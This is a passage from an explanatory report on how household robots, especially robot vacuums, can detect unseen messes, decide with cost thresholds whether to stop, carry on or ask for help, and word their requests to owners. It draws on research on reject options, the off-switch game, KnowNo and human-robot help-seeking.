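Both studies used GPT-4, which is now well behind the best models. Newer models that interpret images directly would probably miss fewer spills and wouldn't rely on a separate program that leaves spills off the list. They would still need an image that shows the spill.

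### A finished task in a dirtier room

Suppose an owner tells a humanoid robot to wipe the kitchen counter, and the cloth it uses has soaked up juice from raw chicken. The robot smoothly wipes the whole counter and hangs up the cloth. The counter looks clean, but the robot has spread bacteria all over it.

None of the monitors in the table is likely to raise an alarm. The images resemble ordinary wiping, so their features stay close to the training data. Successive plans agree because the robot has no trouble with the movement. A probe trained on whether the robot finished wiping would correctly predict success. A language model given the list of objects would not flag a cloth in a kitchen, because cloths are normal there.

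All five monitors predict failure of the assigned task, so they may not detect a negative side effect such as contaminating the counter. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can also miss failures in which the robot's features and movements both look consistent, such as when it confidently ignores an instruction. They advise against relying on its predictions alone for safety around people.

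Some side effects would set off these alarms anyway. A large brown smear may look unlike anything in the training data, and a slippery floor may disrupt the robot's plans. But an alarm about a mess would be mixed in with alarms about ordinary failures. Even a perfect task monitor would have sounded an alarm in 183 of Figure's 420 trials. An owner who gets that many alerts about missed toys and half-folded towels has little reason to suspect that one of them was set off by juice on the rug.

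The probes could learn to detect side effects if their makers changed the labels. SAFE and ReAP both learn from whole runs that someone has marked as successes or failures. If a run were marked as a failure whenever it left the room dirtier, even when the robot finished the job, ReAP might learn to predict a smear before the robot makes it. This would require many runs that left a mess, and someone would have to inspect the room after each run, looking even for messes that are hard to see.

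The robot could also compare the room before and after the job by giving a language model both descriptions and asking which changes the job called for. Tidying involves moving toys into a basket but not leaving a wet patch on the rug, so the check would flag the patch even if no engineer had anticipated spilled juice. But this check comes after the damage unless the robot repeats it during the job, and it would miss the chicken juice because the counter looks the same or better afterwards.

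## When should the robot stop, carry on or ask?

An alarm means that a problem has become more likely, but the robot's best response also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the chance that the robot is spreading a mess, given all its readings. Let L be the further loss if it carries on, not counting damage already done. Let C be the loss from a needless stop, which leaves the floor half-cleaned and means the owner has to restart the run.

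If the robot carries on, its expected cost is pL. If it stops, it loses C only when there was no mess, so its expected cost is (1 - p)C. Stopping is cheaper when

p > C / (L + C)

Suppose L is $300, roughly what carpet cleaning costs, and C is $2. The threshold is then 2/302, or 0.66%, so the robot should stop if there is more than about a 1 in 150 chance that it is spreading something.

The probability p that there is a mess after an alarm depends on how common messes are. Suppose the robot meets a mess on one run in 200, and the detector raises an alarm on 90% of those runs and on 5% of clean ones. Out of 200,000 runs, the 1,000 with a mess produce 900 alarms and the 199,000 clean ones produce 9,950. So 900 of the 10,850 alarms are real, and p is 8.3%.

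Eleven alarms in twelve are therefore false, but the robot should still stop every time, because carrying on after an alarm costs about $25 on average and stopping costs $1.83. If the robot runs every night, the owner gets about 18 false stops and 1.6 true ones a year, and the detector misses a mess about once every five and a half years.

The dollar figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. With 11 false stops for each true one, stopping is worthwhile whenever the loss it prevents (L) is more than about 11 times the cost of a needless stop. In this example, stopping would still be worthwhile if L were as low as $23.

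How often the robot meets a mess matters more. With the same detector and costs, stopping at an alarm is worthwhile only if more than about one run in 2,700 meets a mess, or about once in seven years for a nightly robot. Homes with a puppy easily exceed that rate, but many homes without pets probably don't. Becca's robot was at the other extreme, hitting pet waste between five and ten times in two years. If it ran nightly, the chance of hitting waste on a given run was above 0.66% before any alarm, so on these figures the robot shouldn't have started until somebody had looked at the floor.

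L also shrinks during a run. If L is proportional to the floor area still to be cleaned, the robot in the example should carry on once less than about 7% of the job is left.

Research on software agents supports this focus on what stopping would save. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) interrupted AI agents with corrections at every step of 1,864 recorded tasks and let each run continue to the end. Signals of uncertainty helped identify the runs that would fail, but the best signals for this were not the best for finding the step where a correction would help. Corrections at random steps also made successful runs worse on average. A vacuum's alarm could likewise be correct but come too late for stopping to limit the mess.

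### Declining to decide

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and abstaining as a loss of 0.2, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

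For a robot vacuum, missing a mess is much worse than stopping needlessly. If the two mistakes were equally bad, a robot that was 92% sure the floor was clean should carry on. When a missed mess is 150 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should carry on only if it is more than 99.3% sure.

Chow's rule assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Its tests used remote-sensing images, but household robots have the same problem. A camera model may report 99.5% confidence that the floor is clean but be right only 95% of the time, and the robot will then carry on when it should stop.

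*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for abstaining. In an ambiguity rejection, the input fits more than one answer, as when a clear puddle might be water or urine. In a novelty rejection, the input is unlike the training data, as with a pile flattened by a wheel. Many ordinary classifiers learn the boundaries between classes but not which inputs are common, so they can't make novelty rejections and may confidently label the flattened pile a leaf.

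*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows how conformal prediction can separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones. The method, which is closely related to the calibration used for runtime monitors, returns every label that is reasonably consistent with past examples. If it returns both "clean" and "mess", the input is ambiguous, and if it returns neither, the input is novel. A robot could use another sensor to settle an ambiguous case, but it would probably need to ask a person about a novel one.

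### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot stops and sends the owner a question. Reading it costs the owner $0.50 worth of attention, and there is a 60% chance of a timely answer. If the owner answers correctly, the robot resumes on a clean floor and stays put on a soiled one, so the only cost is the $0.50. If no answer comes, the robot stays put. The expected cost is $0.50 + 0.4 × $1.83, or about $1.23, which is less than the $1.83 for stopping without asking.

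At 3 a.m. the chance of an answer is close to zero. Asking then adds $0.50 to the cost for almost no benefit, so stopping silently is cheapest. With these figures, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a timely answer is above 27%.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes this kind of choice in LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between.

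The vacuum also has two thresholds. With the costs above, it should carry on when p is below 0.43%, stop and ask when p is between 0.43% and 58%, and stop without asking when p is higher. Above 58%, a mess is so likely that the owner's answer is rarely worth the interruption, although the owner will still want to know about the mess.

LookOut withdrew its offer if the user ignored it, which was safe because the user could always open the calendar by hand. If a vacuum treated silence as a reason to carry on, it would spread the mess whenever the owner was asleep. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, says that a robot needs a safe way to wait if a person may take too long to step in. A floor robot can usually wait safely by halting.

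These costs can be measured in time instead of money. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) tested a rule under which a robot practising a task asks a person to reset the scene only if the expected gain is worth more than the person's time, with both measured in seconds. A reset took 8.8 seconds and a success was worth 50 seconds of robot time, so a reset that raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points would be worth 15 seconds of robot time. The robot should ask for that reset unless a second of the person's time is worth more than about 1.7 seconds of its own.

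### Checking another sensor first

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), a simulated robot arm can respond to a failure by acting on its own diagnosis, consulting another of its sensors or asking a person. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong repair 11 and a question 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, a vague reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time.

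With these values, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. At 40%, the average loss is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80%, the average loss is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. If a question adds a loss of 6 units instead of 3, the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

None of the six AI models that Pathak and Krishna tested adjusted properly to the penalty for asking a question. One asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 unit or 10, and another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was no help either. One reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another always reported 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. These were fairly small open models, so the best current ones may well do better. A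 manufacturer can avoid the problem by measuring how often the robot is right and calculating the threshold from that, as Pathak and Krishna recommend.

Checking another sensor was sometimes better than asking. A simple program could use force readings to identify the reason an object had slipped from the gripper in 99% of cases, compared with no more than 55% using images. When the penalty for asking a question was 6 units or more, reading the force data for a penalty of 0.5 units was the best choice for four of the six models.

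A halted vacuum could similarly check its brush current or take a picture with its lamp on. But the check has to be very good before the robot relies on an all-clear. Suppose it catches 90% of messes, wrongly flags 20% of clean floors, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first detector's. An all-clear then lowers p from 8.3% to about 1.1%. That is still above the 0.66% threshold, so the robot should stay halted. At the same false-alarm rate, the check would have to catch about 94% of messes before its all-clear could justify carrying on.

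### Deferring to someone who can't see the floor

Asking also assumes that the person knows better than the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this assumption with a simple model. A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. It aims to benefit the person but is unsure whether the action would. If the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the other two choices, and it is better when the action could turn out either good or bad.

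In the vacuum example, carrying on gains $2 over switching off if the floor is clean and loses $300 if it is soiled. When the probability of a soiled floor is p = 8.3%, carrying on is worth about -$23 on average and switching off is worth $0. Letting a perfectly informed owner decide is worth $1.83 on average, because the owner lets the vacuum carry on only when the floor is clean.

That advantage disappears if the person's choice has nothing to do with the state of the floor. If an owner at work answers without looking and taps "carry on" half the time, deferring is worth about -$11.50, much worse than switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

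They also model a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Owners of floor robots may be less reliable, since a thin film of urine is as hard to see on an expensive carpet as on a cheap one. In the example with a 60% chance of an answer, asking stops being worthwhile if the owner wrongly says "carry on" for more than about 4% of real messes. An owner who inspects the floor in person can probably stay below that rate, but one who glances at a dark photograph on a phone may not.

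*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't. In one example, a person knows which of two operating systems a computer runs, and an AI assistant knows which of them its file-deleting code was written for. If the assistant always waits for permission, the pair score 1 on average. They score 1.75 if it runs code for the older system without asking, since a mismatch there does little harm, and asks only about code for the newer system, which can crash the computer. Asking every time is worse, even though asking carries no penalty in this model, because the person can't see which system the code was written for.

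An owner and a vacuum are often in this position. The owner knows the dog was ill last night, while the robot has detected its brush slowing down. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. A robot could come close to that by sending its owner a picture and its brush readings.

A robot can also defer too much. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain about what people want will wait for permission so often that it is no longer useful.

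### Ways to stop

So far, "stopping" has meant halting in place. A floor robot has other options, and the best one depends largely on whether it has already touched the mess.

| Response | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halt in place | Any further spreading by the robot | Waste soaks in underneath; the robot may be in someone's way |
| Lift the mop and keep vacuuming | Smearing by the mop | Wheels and brushes keep spreading the mess |
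| Avoid the area and clean elsewhere | Contact, if none has happened yet | Dirty wheels carry the mess into other rooms |
| Reverse a short distance | Sitting in a puddle | The wheels may go through the mess a second time |
| Return to the dock | A robot left in the middle of the floor | Dirty wheels leave a new trail all the way back |

If the robot detects a suspicious patch ahead, it is best to avoid the area. If leaving one patch uncleaned costs $0.20 instead of $2, the threshold falls from 0.66% to 0.07%, so the robot can steer around a patch on much weaker evidence than it needs for a halt. Horvitz similarly recommends that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure.

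Once a robot has touched a mess, only halting reliably stops the spread. Lifting the mop also helps if only the mop is dirty, but a robot can rarely detect whether its wheels are clean. If the mess may be waste, returning to the dock is usually the worst choice apart from carrying on, especially if the robot must cross a carpet to get there.

Robots in other settings may need a different order of responses. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence for when a robot has no acceptable action left: brake, reverse to the last position where it had one, search for a new plan, and finally call a person. Reversing is sensible for a robot that has driven into a corner, but a robot with waste on its tyres would leave a new trail of it.

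How a robot responds to a hazard can matter more than exactly how it detects it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot arm that could short-circuit a battery by carrying metal too close to both terminals. Three rules for detecting the danger performed almost equally well when compared across a range of safety margins. But when the arm responded by holding still instead of moving away, the share of tasks it completed fell by about 30 percentage points, with no gain in safety. Moving away worked there because the arm left nothing behind. A floor robot can spread a mess as it moves, so its result could easily be the opposite, which is a good reason to test the response as well as the detection.

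### When stopping does harm

A robot can still cause damage after it stops. If its water tank leaks, or it stops with a soaked mop pressed against a wooden floor, water can collect in one place all night. When the robot stops, it should therefore shut off its water pump and, if possible, lift the mop. A robot that detects a leak might do less damage by driving to a nearby tiled floor.

A robot that halts in a doorway can block a wheelchair or trip someone on the way to the bathroom in the dark. Every stop carries this risk, including the justified ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that one halt in 10,000 causes a fall costing $20,000. That adds $2 to the average cost of a stop, raising it from $1.83 to $3.83. Halting is still far cheaper than carrying on at $25, but it would be better for the robot to move a short distance out of the doorway first, even if that leaves half a metre of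 smear.

Stopping suddenly is riskier for general-purpose robots. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for overseeing robots, gives the example of a care robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Stopping halfway could injure the patient, so the paper treats stopping as a decision with its own risks rather than a safe default. It also cites the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have a procedure for stopping in a safe state.

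A humanoid can't stop by just cutting its power, because it would fall over. According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), its emergency stop has to keep a balancing program running until the robot reaches a stable posture. Even that may fail during a fast run or a sharp turn, and *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that forcing the robot to stop upright can then be worse than a controlled fall. A humanoid that suspects it has juice on its feet while carrying a hot pan should put the pan down before it halts, even if it has to track juice for a few more steps. Halting is much less risky for a floor robot, which is low and stable.

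### Will owners switch it off?

An automatic stop may be worth eighteen false stops a year, but only if the owner leaves the feature on. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alarms, describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people ignore a warning system after too many false alarms. It adds that rare hazards make this worse, because a designer who wants to miss few of them has to accept that a larger share of the alarms will be false.

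Some owners of robot vacuums already disable a safety feature because it stops the robot unnecessarily. Cliff sensors keep a robot from falling down stairs, but they can mistake a dark rug for a drop. In a Wyze forum thread, *Cliff sensor confused by outlines on area rug*, an owner complained that a black-bordered rug kept the robot from cleaning much of the downstairs. Later in the thread, an owner reported solving the problem by taping laminated paper over all four sensors. When a Roborock owner announced a similar plan in *E4 problems with area rugs*, the company suggested covering the sensors with white tags. But *"Virtual Wall" as cliff sensor switch?* mentions a video in which a robot with taped sensors falls down stairs it had previously avoided.

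These are a few forum posts, and a robot that can't clean a room at all is more annoying than one that stops every three weeks. But the posts show that some owners will give up protection to get a clean floor, and may do so crudely.

A manufacturer can allow for this when it sets the threshold. Suppose a quieter setting catches 70% of messes and raises false alarms on 1% of clean runs. In the example home, it would cause fewer than four false stops a year. Including missed messes, it would cost about $171 a year, against $91 for the more sensitive setting and $548 with no detector. The sensitive setting costs less if owners leave it on, but if more than about 18% of owners would turn it off and would have left the quieter one on, the quieter one costs less on average.

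A single setting is a poor compromise because both the threshold and the chance of a mess vary. The table uses the detector from the main example for every case, which overstates how well a robot would detect mercury.

| Illustrative situation | Runs that meet a mess | L | C | p after an alarm | Threshold | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy, carpeted living room | 1 in 200 | $300 | $2 | 8.3% | 0.66% | Stop |
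| Puppy, small tiled room with the door shut | 1 in 200 | $15 | $2 | 8.3% | 11.8% | Carry on |
| Puppy, carpeted living room, guests due in an hour | 1 in 200 | $300 | $30 | 8.3% | 9.1% | Carry on, narrowly |
| No pets, carpeted living room | 1 in 20,000 | $300 | $2 | 0.09% | 0.66% | Carry on |
| Workshop with old mercury instruments | 1 in 20,000 | $10,000 | $2 | 0.09% | 0.02% | Stop |

Some owners already want this kind of control. In *Tapo 30RV Max Plus and black carpet*, Nils Bödeker asked TP-Link for a way to disable the cliff sensors in just one room. LookOut let its users set the two thresholds or enter how much they minded each outcome so that the program could calculate the thresholds. Few people want to enter dollar values for a vacuum, but owners could easily tell it whether they have a pet and which rooms have good rugs.

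There is some evidence that people prefer alerts that depend on context. In *See Something, Say Something* (2026), a mobile robot that adjusted its hazard warnings to the situation raised fewer unnecessary alarms than one with fixed priorities, and 78% of participants preferred it. But the participants were bystanders who didn't live with the robot.

A robot could also learn from its owner's responses. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) suggests showing people every alarm at first and using the ones they dismiss to suppress similar ones later. This would probably work well for a rug tassel that stops the robot every week. But the owner in the main example dismisses about 18 alarms a year and confirms one or two, so a simple learning program could learn to suppress every alarm.

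*From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a more cautious method for a four-legged robot that checks on older people at home. If someone lying on a sofa triggers a safety check and answers that all is well, the system ignores that condition until it clears, then starts watching for it again. A vacuum could likewise ignore a rug tassel for the rest of the run, but check that spot again on later runs in case the dog has been ill there.

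## How should the robot ask for help?

An owner can dismiss an alert caused by a rug tassel only if the robot's message makes clear that a tassel may be the problem. The robot learns little from the answer to a vague alert, and owners stop answering if alerts come too often. Researchers have worked on both problems for more than a decade, mostly with office robots and robot arms.

### Asking when several options remain

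Much of the recent work builds on KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot whose owner tells it to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

The language model receives a written description of the scene and proposes four next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. The robot discards every option that scores below a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

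The threshold comes from conformal calibration, the method some runtime monitors use to limit false alarms. Suppose a manufacturer has 19 practice scenarios with known answers and wants the robot to keep the right option in at least 90% of new scenarios. The manufacturer records the score the model gave the right option in each practice scenario and uses the second lowest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, and a vacuum's model gives 0.55 to carrying on, 0.35 to halting and 0.10 to steering around the patch, the first two options are above it. The vacuum keeps both and asks for help. If carrying on scores 0.9, it is the only option kept, and the vacuum carries on without asking.

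A worse model makes the robot ask for help more often, because when right answers get low scores, the threshold drops and more options pass it. Ren and colleagues saw this when they tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which was biased against options A and B. The robot would have needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model, but its plans still met the 85% success target.

In a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of trials, close to its target of 75%. Without help, the arm completed 38%. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, while a simpler rule with about the same success rate asked at 72%. But KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials, and few owners would keep a vacuum that asked for help on that many of its runs. The test tasks were deliberately ambiguous, however.

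KnowNo's guarantee also depends on a written description that includes everything relevant. If the description lists tiles, a rug and a chair but no puddle, carrying on will probably be the only option left. KnowNo is designed to find out what the person wants, but a robot vacuum already has its owner's goal, a clean floor. It lacks a fact about the floor, and Ren and colleagues did not consider having people supply missing observations.

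### Asking or retraining

KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any step it picks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Their robot arm generates ten possible movement sequences, and a program called a world model predicts what the cameras would show after each. One AI model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, and another compares the sentences with the instruction. Conformal calibration again decides which options to keep, and "none of the above" is always one of the candidates.

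If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one option remains, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot lacks the skill, so it asks a person to take over the controls and then trains on the corrections.

In one task, the arm had to put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or "dirty". Twenty of the 40 instructions were ambiguous, such as a request to move the cup to "a bin". The table shows what happened on those 20.

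| System | Succeeded | Did the wrong thing | Asked for help, rightly | Asked for help needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system without calibration | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| With calibrated questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| With questions and retraining | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Questions clearly helped. The effect of retraining is harder to judge, because it replaced five requests for help with three successes and two failures. That may be a good trade for a cup but could be a bad one for a vacuum, since spreading a mess is far worse than stopping needlessly.

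The method also required less work from people. They controlled the arm for about 6% of the steps in this task, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit, and 16% when the arm asked for help because several copies of its control program disagreed.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the predicted outcomes always match what happens and that the descriptions are correct and complete. An unseen mess breaks these assumptions. A vacuum's world model would have learned mostly from runs over ordinary floors, so it would predict a clean floor behind the mop. The description would be something like "the robot mops the hall", which is what the owner asked for, so the robot would carry on without asking.

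Retraining would not help much with waste either, because even a person steering the vacuum by remote control would have the same brushes and wheels. The best they could do is stop the vacuum and get paper towels.

A vacuum therefore needs something else to trigger its questions, such as an anomaly detector with a threshold based on the downsides of stopping and of carrying on. After the vacuum stops, a method like KnowNo could still help choose which responses to offer the owner.

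### Requests that a stranger can follow

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots are office robots without arms, so they ask people to press lift buttons for them. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-week trial in which one of them, CoBot-2, completed 140 tasks in a little over nine hours, including about an hour of waiting for help with the lift. Even people who had never booked the robot were willing to help.

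Each request named one simple action, such as pushing a button or holding the door. The robot could also catch a wrong answer. If someone wrongly told it that it had reached the right floor, it could detect the mistake on leaving the lift by checking a marker outside the doors. A robot vacuum has no such marker. If the owner wrongly reports that the floor is clean, the vacuum can catch the mistake only if its detector sounds again.

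In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied how a robot can word a request to someone who hasn't been watching. Their robots assembled a small IKEA table and got stuck about once every two minutes, for example because a table leg was out of reach. The software estimated how likely a listener was to understand each of many possible requests.

Suppose there are two white legs and the robot needs the one on the black table. "Give me the white leg" fits both equally, so the listener has a 50% chance of picking the right one. If a longer sentence that mentions the black table scores 0.8 for fitting the right leg and 0.1 for fitting the wrong one, the chance rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The software accepts a longer sentence only when the extra words improve the listener's chance like this.

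Tellex and colleagues showed people a picture of the scene and a request, then asked them which of five videos showed the requested action. With "Help me", 21% chose correctly, about the same as guessing. Fixed templates, which called the parts by number, reached 47%, and the listener-aware sentences reached 64%. Requests that the researchers wrote by hand and refined through trials reached 94%. If a product has only a limited number of common problems, it may therefore be best for a person to write the requests carefully.

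How well people respond to a robot's request also depends on what they already know. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, gave the same requests to people with and without background information, such as labels for the robot's parts. In an online game, 76% of the informed people did what the robot needed, but only 48% of the others did. When the task was to connect two parts, uninformed people did better if the request described a part's shape or colour as well as naming it. The gap was smaller, 74% against 57.5%, when language models wrote the requests, but the researchers tested those requests separately, so the writing may not be what narrowed it.

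The person who finds a stopped vacuum may well be a babysitter or a visiting grandparent who hasn't read the manual, so the robot should say "Check the black roller underneath," which almost anyone can understand, instead of "Check the main brush."

### What the message should contain

Suppose a vacuum drives through something soft in the kitchen at 2:06 p.m. and halts in the hall four minutes later. A useful message might read:

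> The vacuum may have spread something wet. At 2:06 p.m. its brush slowed down next to the kitchen bin, and the floor behind it now looks darker than the floor ahead. It has since crossed the kitchen and two metres of the hall, where it has stopped with its wheels, brushes, suction and mop off. Could you please check the kitchen floor, and look underneath the vacuum before moving it?

The robot's message should state the possible damage first, because the owner may need to keep a child or a dog out of the kitchen. It should also give the robot's whole route since the first odd reading, because the worst of the mess may be a room away from the robot. A map highlighting that route would make it easier to follow.

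The message should include two photographs, one of the floor ahead and one of the floor behind, both taken with the robot's lamp on. A close-up of a dark tile is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The message should also mention the brush, since a thin film may not show up in either picture.

The owner then needs a few choices:

- Keep the vacuum stopped.
- Ask someone at home to look.
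- "I have looked at the floor and it is clean." Resume cleaning.

The last choice is deliberately worded to make owners less likely to tap it without thinking. If an owner sends the robot on without looking, asking can be worse than simply stopping, and a plain "Resume" button makes that mistake more likely. If the owner's phone isn't at home, the app could leave the choice out.

The message includes "may" because most alarms will be false, but it still tells the owner that the robot might have done damage. An owner who read only "Cleaning paused", a milder message that a manufacturer might prefer, could pick up a dripping robot, carry it across the carpet and restart it. Admitting possible damage might reduce the owner's trust in the robot, but finding the smear without a warning would probably reduce it more.

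### Owners who can't see the photograph

The pictures and a red light on the robot don't help an owner who is blind or has very low vision. The words have to be enough on their own, and a phone's screen reader has to be able to read them aloud. The map also needs a text version, such as "from the kitchen bin to the hall, along the left wall".

The owner also has to find the robot without stepping in the mess. A sound from the robot would help the owner find it, but could also lead them straight through the mess. The robot should therefore say where the mess may be, and suggest a way round it if possible, before making any sound to guide the owner.

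Checking the floor is harder. A blind owner can often smell pet waste, but shouldn't have to feel for something that could be bleach or broken glass. The app could offer to send the photographs to a relative or neighbour the owner has chosen in advance. An AI description of the photographs might also help, but it should come from a different model, because the one that missed the mess would probably describe the floor as clean.

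A missed mess is worse for these owners because they are less likely to notice a smear before walking through it. They may reasonably want a more sensitive alarm than other people do.

### Who should answer

Somebody at home is usually the best person to ask, since they can inspect the floor. CoBots similarly began by asking whoever was already at the lift, who could help with almost no effort, and went to look for people in offices only if nobody came. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) reports that going to find someone made tasks about four minutes faster on average than waiting at the lift. A vacuum with dirty wheels shouldn't go looking for anyone, but it can message several people in turn.

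Households will differ in how they want a robot to ask for help. *COMMET* (Li, Peng et al., 2025) describes a system that learns how a user wants a home robot to deal with people who get in its way. For each of 20 scenes, the user chooses what the robot should do, such as wait, speak to the person or ask for instructions, and says how urgent the matter is. A language model then predicts what the user would want in a new situation. COMMET covers only conflicts that people cause, and it assumes that every option on its list would work. A robot that may be making a mess worse shouldn't have the option of carrying on, but the owner's preferences could still determine whom it contacts and how loudly.

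An owner at work can recognise a brown trail in a photograph and phone home, but can't rule out a film of residue that the camera doesn't show.

Third, the robot could ask an employee of its manufacturer for help. 1X, which makes a $20,000 humanoid called NEO, calls this Expert Mode. Fortune (2025) reported in October that for complicated tasks, such as vacuuming or cleaning the bathroom, owners would have to let a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset control the robot and see through its cameras. In a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously.

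A remote operator can be awake at 3 a.m. and may have seen hundreds of similar stops, but looks through the same cameras as the robot. Suppose an operator answers each alarm for $0.50 and always recognises a clean floor. With the costs from the earlier example, asking the operator is better than stopping without asking only if the operator misses fewer than about one mess in 19. That may be realistic for piles of waste but not for urine on pale tiles. A sensible rule would let the operator confirm a mess but not declare the floor clean. The owner would still get a more reliable warning.

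This kind of help lets strangers see inside the home. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers had to agree to this, and that the company also wanted the recordings to train its AI. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product", said Børnich, 1X's chief executive. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* describes an informal poll in which 340 of 870 people chose "Sounds awful and a total breach of privacy". Another 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and only 48 were happy for NEO to train in their home. The respondents aren't a representative sample, but their objection is unsurprising after pictures from Roomba development models leaked.

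A floor robot can get help while revealing far less of the home than a humanoid would. An operator who only has to judge a smear needs two still pictures of the floor, not live video or control of the robot. The software could crop out everything above the skirting board and delete the pictures once the operator has answered. The owner should give permission in advance, because they may be asleep when the robot needs help, and should be able to exclude rooms. A humanoid's operator needs much wider access, but can also use the robot to wipe up the mess.

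### How people react to being asked

*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns that too many questions overload the person answering them. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (2012), Rosenthal and Veloso asked 50 people when they would be willing to help a CoBot. Their willingness depended on whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked that week and how recently it had asked.

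One of the questions describes a situation similar to a false alarm. People imagined leaving their office to help at the lift and finding somebody there who could have done it. In that case, 47% said they would be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody else had been there. Most people, 83%, would still help again at some point. These answers were about imagined events, but most of a vacuum's requests for help would also turn out to be unnecessary, so owners could become less willing to respond over time. Explaining in each message what set off the alarm would help, because an owner who found a tassel in the brush could then see that the robot had a reason to stop.

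Unclear requests are also tiring. In the study by Ekpo and colleagues, people without background information reported a higher workload, and clearer requests were associated with a lower workload for everyone. When Tellex and colleagues had 16 people work alongside their furniture robots, those who heard only "Please help me" often complained that they didn't know what the robot wanted. With the listener-aware requests, the share of interventions without a mistake rose from 57% to 78%.

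Tone matters somewhat less than clarity. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared playful, caring and work-like requests in 216 encounters. People were most willing to help when the request was playful and least willing when it was work-like. But when playful or caring requests failed, it was because people hadn't fully understood them. A joke might suit a vacuum stuck under a sofa, but it would be a poor way to tell someone that there may be dog waste on the carpet.

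### When nobody answers

The robots in these studies did different things when nobody responded. The furniture robots waited 60 seconds and then moved on to another part of the job. CoBot-2 emailed the research team after five minutes without help. But if nobody pressed the button at the end of a task, it marked the task as complete and left.

A vacuum that suspects a mess should stay halted while it asks for help and until somebody has checked the floor, however long that takes. It shouldn't drive to the dock or begin its next scheduled run. If the first person doesn't reply within a few minutes, it can message the next person on the owner's list, and then an operator if the owner has agreed to that. After that, an occasional reminder is enough, because a halted robot is no longer spreading the mess.

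People and pets can still walk through the mess after the robot stops, as Jesse Newton's young son did, so owners should be able to choose in advance whether a stop at night wakes them. Most would probably choose not to be woken, and for them the robot should send a silent notification and show a dim light so nobody trips over it. The phone should show the warning again when its morning alarm goes off, before anyone walks into the kitchen.

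The robot should also store the warning so that a flat battery doesn't erase it, and pressing the start button should repeat the warning instead of restarting the run. A robot that can detect when somebody picks it up, as iRobot's Create 3 can, could then play a short spoken warning about its wheels. Until somebody has checked the floor, the app should list the run as "stopped, floor not checked".

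## Can a robot be trained to be cautious?

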